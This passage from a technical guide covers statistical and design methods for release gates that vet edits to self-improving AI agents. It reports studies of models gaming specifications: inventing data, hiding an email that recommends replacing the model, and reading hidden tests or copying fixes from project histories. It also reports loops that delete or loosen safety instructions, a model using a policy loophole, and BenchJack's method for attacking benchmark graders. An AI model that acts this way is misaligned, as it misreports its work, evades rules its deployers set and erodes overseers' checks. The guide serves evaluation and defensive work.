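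| 0 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| 5 | 13 | 16 | 24 |

At λ = 2, the refund candidate's weighted gain is barely positive (30 − 28 = 2), and its p-value is about 49%. It also breaks 14 of the 130 conversations that the incumbent handled, so any cap below 10.8% would block it too. Whether the shop should accept it depends on how much worse a newly mishandled refund is than one that the agent was already mishandling, which can't be determined statistically.

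Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with greedy acceptance in 20 settings, pairing each of five benchmarks with each of four language models. The regression rate, meaning the share of previously solved cases that an accepted edit breaks, was lower with SAGE in 19 settings and the same in one. With DeepSeek-V4, it fell from 42.8% to 0% on questions about office documents and from 36.5% to 0% on a mathematics benchmark, but only from 4.8% to 3.7% on a search benchmark where greedy acceptance broke few cases. A gate that accepted no edits would also have a regression rate of zero, so the final scores are more informative. SAGE's final scores were higher than those of greedy acceptance in all 20 settings, by 8.7 points on average. The paired comparison alone accounted for about 6.2 of those points, and the significance test added the other 2.5.

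Those are large gains, but the paper doesn't report error bars or the number of repeated runs, so it's unclear how much of them could be noise. It also doesn't report the values of λ, α or the cap. As with PACE, the guarantee covers only single comparisons, and the method needs graders that return a plain pass or fail.

A weight of 2 can also be too harsh on unreliable systems. Suppose the incumbent passes every case 70% of the time and the candidate passes every case 80% of the time. With one trial each, the candidate alone passes 24% of cases and the incumbent alone passes 14%. That is fewer than two wins per loss, so SAGE at λ = 2 will tend to reject this 10-point improvement however many cases the team adds. More trials per case would help. With five trials per version and the majority result counted, wins outnumber losses by more than three to one.

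### Ruling out a loss

McNemar's test, PACE and SAGE all require proof of a gain. Often a team doesn't need a gain, for example when the candidate is cheaper or faster and only has to be about as good. Suppose the shop tries a cheaper model that wins 20 of the 200 conversations and loses 22. McNemar's test finds no significant difference, but this doesn't prove that nothing got worse. The measured change is −1 point with a standard error of 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a drop of more than 6 points.

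Medical researchers have a standard method for this problem, the non-inferiority trial. They decide in advance how large a loss they would tolerate, called the margin, and start from the assumption that the new treatment is worse by at least that much. They reject that assumption only if the lower limit of the confidence interval for the difference lies above the margin (Cuzick and Sasieni, 2022, *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*). With a margin of −3 points, the cheaper model fails because its lower limit is −6.3. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, point out that a new treatment can be both non-inferior and demonstrably worse, as when the margin is −3 and the interval runs from −2.7 to −1.5.

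Schumi and Wittes also warn that carelessness makes non-inferiority easier to show. If a trial accidentally gives both groups the same mixture of treatments, it will find no difference, and the new treatment will pass. The same could happen at a gate if a configuration error sends the candidate's requests to the incumbent. A team can guard against this by running a deliberately damaged version through the gate and checking that it fails.

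Repeated non-inferiority tests can also let quality drift downwards, which drug researchers call biocreep. With a margin of 3 points, ten releases that each lose 2 points could all pass if each is compared only with its predecessor, and the tenth would be 20 points worse than the original. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated this drift for medical software that its manufacturer keeps updating. Drift occurred regularly under simple policies that tested each update at a fixed error level. Policies that controlled errors across the whole series of updates reduced the drift and still approved most of the useful updates. A simpler safeguard is to compare every candidate with a fixed early version as well as with the incumbent, though this doesn't protect gains made after that early version.

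Many gates require both kinds of proof. Feng and colleagues call an update acceptable if it is non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* also requires the gain on the main test to exceed a minimum useful size that the team sets beforehand.

### How many cases a gate needs

A test can detect a drop reliably only if it has enough cases. The chance that it detects a real difference of a given size is its power. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a paper on language-processing experiments, shows that the power of a paired test depends on the number of cases, the true difference, and how often the two versions get the same result. If a share d of cases change and the true difference is δ, the number of cases needed is approximately

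n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (d − δ²)/δ²

where z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. To detect a 3-point drop when 10% of cases change, the team needs 2.487² × (0.10 − 0.0009)/0.0009, or about 680 paired cases. Showing non-inferiority with a 3-point margin takes about as many, if the versions are in fact equally good and the team wants an 80% chance of a pass.

On the refund gate's suite, 22% of cases changed, so the gate would need about 1,500 conversations to detect a 3-point drop. It has only 200, so it would detect such a drop about 23% of the time, and the smallest drop it could detect with 80% power is about 8 points. Before it has a candidate, a team can estimate part of d by running the incumbent twice, because any case that changes between the runs changed by chance. Detecting a 1-point drop takes about nine times as many cases as detecting a 3-point drop, so most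 teams will have to accept that small regressions get through.

Rare, serious failures require a different calculation. The refund gate's hard limits allow no forbidden refunds. Suppose the candidate makes none in 200 conversations. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent cases would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The candidate's true rate could therefore be as high as 1.5%, or 150 forbidden refunds in every 10,000 conversations. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure. The cases must also resemble real use, because a clean record on easy conversations is weak evidence about difficult ones. Wu and colleagues likewise report an upper limit of 0.192% after seeing no false accepts in 2,000 simulated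 runs, using a slightly more conservative formula.

### Good changes that strict rules reject

A rule that protects against luck always rejects some real improvements. When ZayxShawn planted a smaller improvement of about 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them, while greedy acceptance captured all 18 but also accepted some harmful changes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PACE accepted only 4% to 16% of the candidates that improved the test score, compared with 38% to 60% for greedy acceptance. Almost none of the changes PACE accepted were false gains, yet greedy acceptance finished with a higher score in four of the six combinations of model and benchmark. The starting agents contained planted weaknesses, so large improvements were easy to find, and an occasional bad change mattered less than it would for a mature product.

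Guarantees that cover a whole run require stronger evidence for each candidate. Wu and colleagues limit the chance of any false accept, however many candidates are tested, by giving each test a smaller share of a total error budget than the one before. With a 5% budget, test number k gets 0.05/(k(k + 1)). At the tenth test this is about 0.00045, and a PACE-style bet of 0.5 would need 19 straight wins instead of the eight needed at 5%. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses a similar budget for an unlimited series of edits, with an extra correction for edits that change the kind of cases the agent meets.

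The evidence that this extra strictness helps is weak. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, a rule that accepted any candidate with a higher score on eight cases accepted a harmful change in 76.5% of runs. Tests on fresh cases eliminated those errors whether the 5% limit applied to each candidate or to the whole run. In another set of simulations, the whole-run limit cut the share of runs with a false accept from 3–4% to about 0.2%. But nearly all the false accepts it prevented were changes with no effect, and final performance was lower because it rejected more of the useful changes.

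Gao and colleagues also tried two whole-run gates based on an earlier version of Wu's framework. Together, the gates accepted only three changes in 60 runs, even though their settings allowed up to a 50% chance of at least one false accept per run. Such a gate is safe mainly because it rarely changes the system. Under the standard formula for one of them, a candidate tested on 40 cases needed a measured gain of about 32 points in the first round and 52 points in the thirtieth.

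The TRUST gate compromises by limiting the average share of accepted changes that are seriously worse, instead of the chance of a single mistake. It tests for non-inferiority, so a candidate can pass without showing a gain, and it requires more evidence from cases that earlier rounds have already used. In the main experiment, the guarantee was that on average at most 30% of accepted changes would be worse by 10 points or more. That is a weak guarantee, but in practice only 2.8% of accepted changes brought no gain. The final gain averaged 24.8 points, compared with 23.6 for greedy acceptance and 22.4 for PACE. Those averages are close, and the comparison comes from TRUST's own designers, but TRUST avoided nearly all of the drops that occurred along the way with greedy acceptance.

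The rule's strictness should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Wrongly accepting a change to the refund agent may send money to the wrong people, while wrongly blocking one only delays an improvement, so a strict rule makes sense there. For a tool that suggests headlines to an editor, missing improvements may do more harm than accepting an occasional useless change. ZayxShawn recommends a looser threshold or a larger test set when the likely gains are tiny and missing one would do a lot of harm.

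Teams can also test several small improvements as a bundle. A change that improves the score by 1 point and alters the results of 10% of cases needs about 6,200 paired cases for an 80% chance of passing. Five such changes together might gain 5 points, and even if they altered the results of 20% of cases, the bundle would need only about 490 paired cases for the same chance. But a bundle can pass because four of its changes help, even though the fifth does harm.

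## Gates with several conditions and the safeguards they can lose

A single score that adds several measures together can hide harm, just as a bundle of changes can, because a gain on one measure can offset a loss on another. To prevent this, a team can set a minimum level for each measure. It can also give some conditions a veto, so that a candidate that fails any one of them is rejected regardless of its other results.

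### Weighted totals and minimum levels

Suppose the shop scores both versions of the refund agent from 0 to 100 on three measures. The candidate handles more conversations correctly and has a friendlier tone, but it makes six forbidden refunds in 200 conversations, while the incumbent makes none.

| Measure | Weight | Minimum | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations handled correctly | 0.5 | 65 | 65 | 73 |
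| Tone | 0.2 | 75 | 80 | 85 |
| Conversations without a forbidden refund | 0.3 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Weighted total | | | 78.5 | 82.6 |

A gate that accepts any rise in the weighted total accepts this candidate, while a gate with the minimum levels rejects it on the same scores because of the forbidden refunds.

With these weights, the 8-point gain in correct handling alone could offset 26 forbidden refunds in 200 conversations. Raising the weight on forbidden refunds helps only when it is so high that the total measures little else. If the other two weights keep their ratio, that weight has to exceed 70% before the total falls for this candidate, and 93% for a candidate with only one forbidden refund.

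Minimum levels have a weakness too, since they don't catch changes above the minimum. If the minimum for the last measure were 95, the fall from 100 to 97 would pass, so the gate also needs a limit on how far a candidate may drop below the incumbent. Each added condition also raises the chance of blocking a good candidate by bad luck. Once a candidate has met the minimums, a weighted total still makes sense for things the shop would trade against each other, such as cost and speed.

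### Two release gates from 2026

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a gate made entirely of minimum levels, which tested a marketing-analytics agent during four weeks of development. A new build had to meet five conditions:

- it completes at least 80% of its test tasks;
- it keeps track of the context in at least 90% of multi-turn research conversations;
- 95% of its responses arrive within 15 seconds;
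- it passes at least 95% of the safety tests;
- it cites a source in at least 80% of the answers that need one.

The gate promotes a build that meets all five targets, rolls back a build that falls below 70% of any target, and holds the rest for people to examine. In 38 runs, it promoted 36 builds, rolled back two and held none. Both rollbacks came in the first two runs, when the agent cited sources in only half of the answers that needed them. Both builds had completed all their tasks, so a gate based on task success would have promoted them. This supports having a separate condition for citations, but the trial didn't test the other four conditions because they never changed a decision.

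Setting the rollback line at 70% of every target also suits citations better than safety. For the safety tests that line is 66.5%, so a build that failed 30% of them would only go on hold. The paper's pseudocode applies the same "less than" comparison to response times, which, taken literally, would roll back the fastest builds. When two people rated 60 of the test cases without seeing the gate's verdicts, one agreed with the gate on 67% of them and the other on 63%. Part of the disagreement arose because 16 of the 20 cases that the gate had failed were too slow, which nobody can tell from the text of a response.

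*LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) combines a weighted total with a veto. The total covers task success, policy compliance, faithfulness to sources, document retrieval, cost and speed, with weights that depend on whether the team puts cost, risk or speed first. Policy compliance gets between 15% and 25% of the weight, and a version that violates policy fails whatever its total. If a measure has no result, the formula leaves it out and rescales the others, so losing a bad result can raise the total. The harness lists the missing measures beside the score, but it is safer to count a condition without a result as not passed, as the refund gate does.

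Maiorano tested this gate with two deliberately damaged prompts for a GPT-4.1 agent that routes support tickets to departments. One lacked the key safety rules and the other skewed the routing. The gate rejected both on 60 tickets from each of two datasets. Removing the safety rules raised routing accuracy on customer-support tickets from 28.3% to 35.0%, but cut the share of tickets that passed the policy check from 96.7% to zero. A gate that checked only routing accuracy would have accepted that prompt.

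Damage on that scale is easy to detect, but the skewed prompt lowered policy compliance on IT tickets by only 2 points, or about one ticket in 60. A gate strict enough to reject that candidate may also reject unchanged prompts by chance, and the paper doesn't report how often this happens. Comparing each prompt with the previous one also doesn't show whether the previous one was good. In larger runs, GPT-4.1 routed about 40% of the IT tickets correctly, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies routed 88% correctly.

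### Inspecting the change itself

A gate can also read the proposed change before it runs any tests. Jiang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessEvolve*, do this in a system that automatically rewrites an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools and code around a fixed model. The part of the system that writes the edits has access to failed tasks and their correct answers, so it could raise the score by copying those answers into the harness, much like the instruction about order 48213. A separate agent therefore inspects every edited file for two things:

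- Leaked answers. A language model rates from 0 to 1 how far the edit embeds failed questions and their answers, and a rating above 0.8 blocks it.
- Accumulated examples. More than five new worked examples in a file also block the edit.

An edit that passes then goes through a performance test. Accuracy must not fall on the current batch of 40 tasks, and it may fall by at most 2.5 points, or one task, on either of the two previous batches. The paper describes the first condition as requiring an improvement, but the required gain in the experiments was zero, so a tie passes.

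On a set of questions about telecom networks, the final agent reached 86.9% accuracy with the inspection and 80.1% without it. This is one comparison on a private benchmark, without error bars, but it fits the idea that copied answers don't help with new questions. The limit on examples counts only new ones, so examples could still build up over many edits.

Neither check tests for harm. An edit that deleted the refund agent's identity check would pass as long as accuracy stayed level, because it would leak no answers and add no examples.

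### Deletions that cause no measured harm

Adding a harm test closes only part of this gap, according to *Masked Erosion*, an October 2026 study by Hau-Sing So, Daixian Liu and Weicai Long. Suppose three instructions keep the refund agent from paying the wrong person. It must match the customer's name to the order, confirm a code sent to the account's email address, and refund only to the original card. While the code check works, deleting the name check sends no money to the wrong person, so a harm test detects no harm. The gate's decision then depends on task success alone, which may even rise because fewer honest customers get stuck. Repeated deletions like this can leave only one safeguard.

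Liu and Long call such a deletion masked. They call a harness protected if harm occurs in at most 5% of tasks designed to provoke it, and define its margin as the smallest number of safeguards whose removal would end that protection. A masked deletion can lower the margin without changing the measured harm.

The team used two simulated environments. In AppWorld, an agent works with a user's apps and keeps notes of login details. In the trap tasks, one note holds another person's working login, and using it counts as harm. In OpsSim, an agent clears old entries from a computer system, and deleting an entry that is still in use counts as harm. Each environment has four written safeguards, and the team measured harm under all 16 combinations of them. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent in AppWorld, harm occurred in 69% of the trap tasks without safeguards and in none with all four. Either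 of two safeguards was enough on its own to prevent harm, so the starting margin was 2.

The team then ran 411 self-improvement loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of them, the proposal in each round was to delete one randomly chosen safeguard. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the harness freely. Most loops lasted eight rounds and tested each proposal on 40 tasks, about four of which were traps.

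After a masked deletion, new harm appeared in 1.6% of trap tasks, compared with 42% after a deletion that ended protection. At the lower rate, the chance of seeing any new harm in four trap tasks is 1 − (1 − 0.016)^4, or about 6%. Weighted totals and vetoes have little effect when harm rarely appears in the results. When the team judged its recorded AppWorld decisions again, even an unlimited penalty for harm reduced the acceptance of masked deletions only from 57% to 56%.

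Task success gave little protection either. In AppWorld the deletions hardly affected it, so chance decided most cases. The greedy gate accepted 48% of proposed deletions, and five of its six loops ended unprotected. The paired gate, which used McNemar's test, accepted 4%, and all six of its loops stayed protected. But it accepted a real improvement of 7.5 points only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the greedy gate. The paired gate's few mistakes also add up over many rounds, and the team projects that a loop using it has a 19% chance of ending unprotected after 64 rounds and a 77% chance after 200.

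### Why a larger batch can remove more safeguards

A significance test protects a safeguard only if deleting it brings no real gain. In one version of OpsSim, the agent had only three steps per task, and following the safeguards used up those steps. It completed 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Because deleting safeguards raised task success, the paired gate often allowed it, and four of the gate's first six loops lost protection.

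Larger batches make this worse. If a deletion raises success by g, the results of single tasks differ between the two versions with standard deviation σ, and the batch has n tasks, the paired gate accepts the deletion with probability of about

Φ(g√n/σ − 1.645),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the refund agent's name check costs 3 points of success and affects the result in 10% of conversations, while the other safeguards hide any harm from its removal. A paired test would approve the deletion about 38% of the time with 200 conversations and about 80% of the time with 680. The previous section's advice to use more cases still holds for detecting gains, but here the gain is real and the score omits what the shop gives up for it.

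In the experiments, as the formula predicts, larger batches led to the loss of safeguards that lowered the score less. The team had the agent in OpsSim ask an entry's owner for permission, and varied how much this safeguard lowered the score by letting some owners never reply. When it lowered the score by 15 points, all six loops with 20-task batches kept the safeguard and all six with 40-task batches lost it. With 120-task batches, five of six loops lost it at both 3 and 8 points, compared with none at 3 points and one at 8 points for 40-task batches. However, the 120-task batches drew repeatedly on a small pool of tasks, and counting each task once would have reversed 4 of their 10 acceptances. The evidence for the effect of batch size is therefore better than the evidence for the exact score reduction at which a safeguard is lost.

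### When the model changes

A lost safeguard may start to matter when the team moves the same harness to another model, perhaps a cheaper one. In one AppWorld loop, the gate checked every trap task in its batch and accepted three deletions, none of which had shown new harm. The final harness had a harm rate of 0.025 with DeepSeek, the model used in the loop, and 0.575 with Qwen3-30B, a weaker model. With all four original safeguards, Qwen3-30B caused no harm in the same test. It relied mainly on the label naming each login's owner, which the loop had deleted because DeepSeek could manage without it.

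Qwen3-30B completes only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few teams would choose it for this work. Two stronger models had harm rates of at most 0.05 with the same harness. Strong models may also avoid a harm without any written rule. In a separate simulation of retail customer service, the team removed the instruction to get a customer's consent before changing anything, and DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. Tests on such a model make the rule look useless, but a replacement model with different habits may need it.

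The study shows what gates do when something keeps proposing deletions, but it doesn't estimate how often that happens in practice. When a language model rewrote the harness freely, it rarely deleted a whole safeguard, but it did loosen the wording. The gates accepted ten changes to safety text in those loops, and seven of them relaxed a check.

Liu and Long recorded their predictions before each round of experiments. Of the 177 predictions, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 were partly right, and they couldn't score the other 6. Of the 14 tests behind the main claims, 7 held, and none of the misses reversed a claim. The record is unusually open, but they attributed the AppWorld deletions to chance only after an earlier prediction had failed, so that explanation needs a new test more than the rest.

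### Freezing safety text and testing with one safeguard removed

The simplest remedy is to freeze the safety text, so that the system can edit everything except those instructions. The other main remedy is to test each candidate several times, removing a different safeguard each time, and accept it only if harm stays at or below 5% in every test. The table compares both remedies with the ordinary gates. Each entry covers six loops that used DeepSeek.

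| Gate | AppWorld: loops that lost protection | AppWorld: harm under Qwen3-30B | OpsSim, costly safeguards: loops that lost protection | OpsSim: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 | 48% | 5 | 100% |
| Greedy, with a veto on new harm in the batch | 1 | 40% | 4 | 99% |
| Paired test | 0 | 0.4% | 4 | 100% |
| Greedy, with one safeguard frozen | not tested | not tested | 0 | 95% |
| Greedy, with one safeguard removed at a time | 0 | 4% | 0 | 65% |

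Freezing lowered task success by only about 5 points in OpsSim, because the loops could still delete other safeguards that substantially reduced it. In four AppWorld loops with free rewriting, freezing all the safety text was associated with the highest task success of any gate, at 72.5%. But the team has to know which text matters, and new text elsewhere can undermine it. For example, one of those loops added a tip that discouraged "extra profile/account checks". GEPA, a publicly available prompt optimiser, kept the safety rules word for word in all three of its runs. But in two of them it rewrote the template for the agent's notes into an instruction to use the stored logins, and under Qwen3-30B the resulting harnesses misused logins in 2 and 5 of 40 runs.

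Testing with one safeguard removed directly checks whether the agent has a backup, but it lowers task success more. In OpsSim it kept three of the four safeguards, but task success was 35 points lower than with the greedy gate. It can also miss weakened wording, as it did in all three AppWorld loops with free rewriting. It suits only safeguards that overlap. If each one guards against a different harm, removing any of them will cause harm, and the gate will reject every edit to the safety text, including improvements. In that case, the team found that a large ordinary harm test was enough. With 120 trap runs per candidate, it blocked all 23 harmful deletions that the greedy rule would have accepted.

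For a refund agent with four overlapping safeguards, running 30 trap conversations for each removal would add 120 runs per candidate. A version with a true harm rate of 10% would still pass its 30 conversations about 18% of the time, because the rule allows one harmful result. To show with 95% confidence that harm is below 5%, the shop would need about 60 conversations without harm for each removal, or 240 in total. The shop can avoid some of this testing by enforcing the 100-dollar limit and the identity check in the payment software, where no edit to the agent's instructions can remove them. Safeguards that remain in the instructions need a new harm test each time the shop changes the model.

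## Graders that can be satisfied without doing the task

Paired comparisons, minimum levels and harm tests all depend on the grader's verdicts, which can be wrong. A grader can pass work that doesn't meet the goal, like the refund grader that reads only the agent's closing message. It can also fail work that does, for example if it looks for "$40.00" and the agent writes "40 dollars".

Suppose a version handles a share q of cases correctly, and the grader passes a share a of its bad work and fails a share b of its good work. The measured pass rate is

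q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a.

If the grader's error rates a and b are the same for both versions, the measured difference in pass rate is the real difference multiplied by 1 − a − b. With a at 10% and b at 20%, a real gain of 8 points is measured as 5.6. The gate needs more cases to detect the smaller difference, but the better version still scores higher on average.

Grader errors do more damage when their rates differ between the two versions. Suppose both versions handle 65% of conversations correctly, but the candidate ends its failed conversations with a confident confirmation. If the grader passes 30% of the candidate's bad work and 5% of the incumbent's, the candidate scores almost 9 points higher without being any better. Wrongly failing good work can also hide a real gain. Suppose the candidate handles 75% of conversations correctly and the incumbent still handles 65%, but the candidate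 sometimes uses methods that the test's author didn't foresee. If the grader fails 15% of the candidate's good work and 2% of the incumbent's, both versions score about 64%.

### Where wrong passes come from

The table lists common weaknesses in general terms, with a repair for each.

| Weakness | Why bad work passes | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Visible answers | The agent can find the solution in its files, in the project's history or on the web | Remove the answers, restrict access and check the logs for lookups |
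| State left over from earlier trials | The agent finds files or records from a previous attempt | Start every trial in a fresh environment |
| Incomplete tests | The tests check only part of the request | Add tests for the missing parts, and confirm that half-finished work fails |
| Persuadable model judge | Wording in the reply sways the judge | Show the judge the records as well as the reply, and compare its verdicts with those of experts |
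| Results within the agent's control | The agent's work can change what the grader reads | Run the grader outside the agent's environment |

Experienced teams make these mistakes too. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the record of code changes from earlier trials. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard withdrew one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's demonstration file contained examples from the test set, according to its *TAU-bench Airline* page.

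Model judges are harder to repair because their errors are less regular. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which strong judges agreed with human raters on more than 80% of open-ended chats. It also cites evidence that the order of the answers, their length and the order of the grading criteria can bias a judge. A judge that disagreed with people on 20% of the 200 refund conversations would produce 40 disputed verdicts, nearly as many as the 44 changed cases that decided the comparison. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each quality, writing clear criteria, and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when the evidence is insufficient.

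In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) searched ten popular agent benchmarks for such weaknesses. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark grades work, look for flaws and build an attack that demonstrates them. The attack must use the benchmark's official entry point and only the information and actions available to a model under test. BenchJack found 219 flaws, and its attacks achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task. The most damaging flaws were environments shared by agent and grader, and graders that relied on results the agent could alter.

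A second coding agent then repaired the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all of the original attacks, but when BenchJack attacked again, the number of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four benchmarks. Further rounds of attack and repair brought the share of vulnerable tasks below 10% in those four. In two of them BenchJack found no more attacks, though some may still exist. The other benchmarks had deeper problems, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process, and Wang and colleagues concluded that these need a redesign. It therefore takes less work to separate the agent from the grader when first building a gate than to do it later.

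### How often models game a specification

An attack that a tool can build isn't necessarily one that a model under test will use. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured what models do when nobody asks them to cheat. They define specification gaming as an action that scores well on an evaluation but that the developers or users didn't intend. They built eight settings:

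- Customer service: the model should send every customer a rating link, and games the specification by withholding it more often from hostile customers than from friendly ones.
- Data entry: one of the task files is empty, and the model invents an answer instead of reporting the problem.
- Email assistant: the model hides an email that recommends replacing it, more often than an email about replacing another product.
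- Sales: the model logs an invalid sale to reach its quota.
- Programming, easy and hard: one of the tests expects a wrong output, and the model writes code that passes it anyway.
- Multiple choice, two versions: the model picks a wrong or harmful answer after learning that it will score well.

Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

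They then compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, often for passing automatic checks in mathematics and programming. The gaming rate rose in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. On average, it rose by 43% in the settings without programming and roughly quadrupled (a 301% increase) in those with it. Part of the increase may reflect ability, because some models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to game them before this training. The models in one pair also differed in another kind of training. Still, the results suggest that a candidate with more reinforcement learning than the incumbent may get more wrong passes from the same grader.

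More reasoning also raised the rate slightly. All six models with adjustable reasoning effort gamed more at the high setting than at the low one, although the error bars overlapped for three of them.

Instructions reduced gaming more in some settings than in others. When the prompt told models to skip any data-entry task they couldn't solve, the gaming rate fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. A similar option worked less well in the programming settings. Telling models not to use a particular exploit nearly eliminated gaming in the sales setting but made less difference in programming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that these prompts named the exact exploit, which a real team often won't know in advance.

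### When the scoring of cheating decides the result

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June 2026 when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating, and it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model obtained information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

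The time horizon depended mainly on how METR scored those attempts. Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the longest and most informative tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

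The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours. If a gate had required GPT-5.6 Sol to beat that model, whether GPT-5.6 Sol passed could therefore have depended on a scoring rule unrelated to GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

Counting cheating as failure can badly understate what a model can do. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports results that Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, obtained on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks from real projects. Claude Opus 4.8 Max passed 87.1% of the tasks, but in 63% of those successes it had looked up the fix in the project's history or on the web. Counting those successes as failures would lower the score to about 32%. When Cursor blocked the history and restricted web access, the model scored 73.0%, so it could solve most of the tasks whose answers it had looked up.

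The best response is therefore to close the gap and run both versions again. If there isn't time, the gate's rules should count the attempt as a failure, because the agent didn't do the work, and require such attempts to be counted separately. A fall in detected cheating can also be a bad sign. METR says that if future models show much less visible misbehaviour, it may become more worried that they have learned to evade detection.

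### Good work that fails

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. Its score rose to 78% when researchers ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, and to 95% after they repaired the grading.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the benchmark's maintainers, explains the grading errors. The maintainers had run each task three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from those runs. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Some task descriptions were also so vague that the grader failed answers based on reasonable readings of them. The maintainers marked eight of Opus 4.5's answers correct by hand and removed a ninth task because its dataset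 was no longer online.

These faults had gone unnoticed because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was new. Few agents got far enough for the grader to wrongly reject them, so the faults penalised the strongest agents most. The effect of the harness also varied by model. Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher in the maintainers' own harness than in Claude Code. A gate should therefore test each version in the harness it will use after release.

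OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports similar faults in that benchmark, a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. An agent has to fix a described bug without seeing the tests that will grade the fix. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one test required a function with a particular name, so it rejected equally good fixes that used another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

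Tests like these also reward memorisation, because a model that has seen the original fix can pass them even where a good solution to the stated problem might fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. On one of them, the model's reasoning included an unstated parameter from the software's release notes.

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but it withdrew that advice within five months, after an audit of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher confirmed faults in 200 of these (27.4% of the public tasks), and engineers found faults in 249 (34.1%).

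The engineers also judged incomplete tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Such tests let unfinished work pass. The other faulty tasks make up about 25% of the benchmark, and many of them can fail good work. An agent that failed all of these other tasks would score at most about 75%, yet leading models have reached 80.3%, according to OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4.8 Max scored 87.1% before Cursor restricted its access. Some agents probably guessed the missing requirements, and others may have found the answers. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

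The choice of cases to audit affects the result. OpenAI chose the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems because its model tended to fail them. This is a good way to find correct solutions that were graded as failures, but a poor way to find incorrect ones that passed. A team that reviews only the candidate's failures can only raise the candidate's score. It should also review a sample of passes, and apply every correction to both versions.

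### A loophole that helped the customer

People sometimes disagree about whether behavior graded as a failure was actually wrong. In τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, an airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy bookings, and the grader counts a refusal as the correct response. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes two ways the model got around this rule. Sometimes it cancelled the booking and made a new one. In other cases it upgraded the customer to a higher cabin and then changed the flight. The policy allowed both the upgrade and flight changes in the higher cabin. The grader marked all of these conversations as failures.

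The case for passing the agent is that it broke no written rule. The customer paid the airline's price for the upgrade and got a flight they could use. Anthropic's evaluation guide calls this a better solution for the user, and says a task description should make clear everything the grader checks. An agent that read this policy carefully could not have known it had to refuse. Failing agents that use the loophole also favours weaker agents that refuse only because they never notice it.

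The argument for counting this as a failure is that the airline wants customers with the cheapest tickets to keep their original flights. If every agent used the loophole, the rule would do almost nothing. The airline deploys the agent, so the agent can't judge its actions only by whether they help one customer. The model also seemed to act out of sympathy for people in distress, which a customer could exploit by inventing a sad story. A refund agent with the same habit might split a $250 refund into three payments to stay below its $100 limit.

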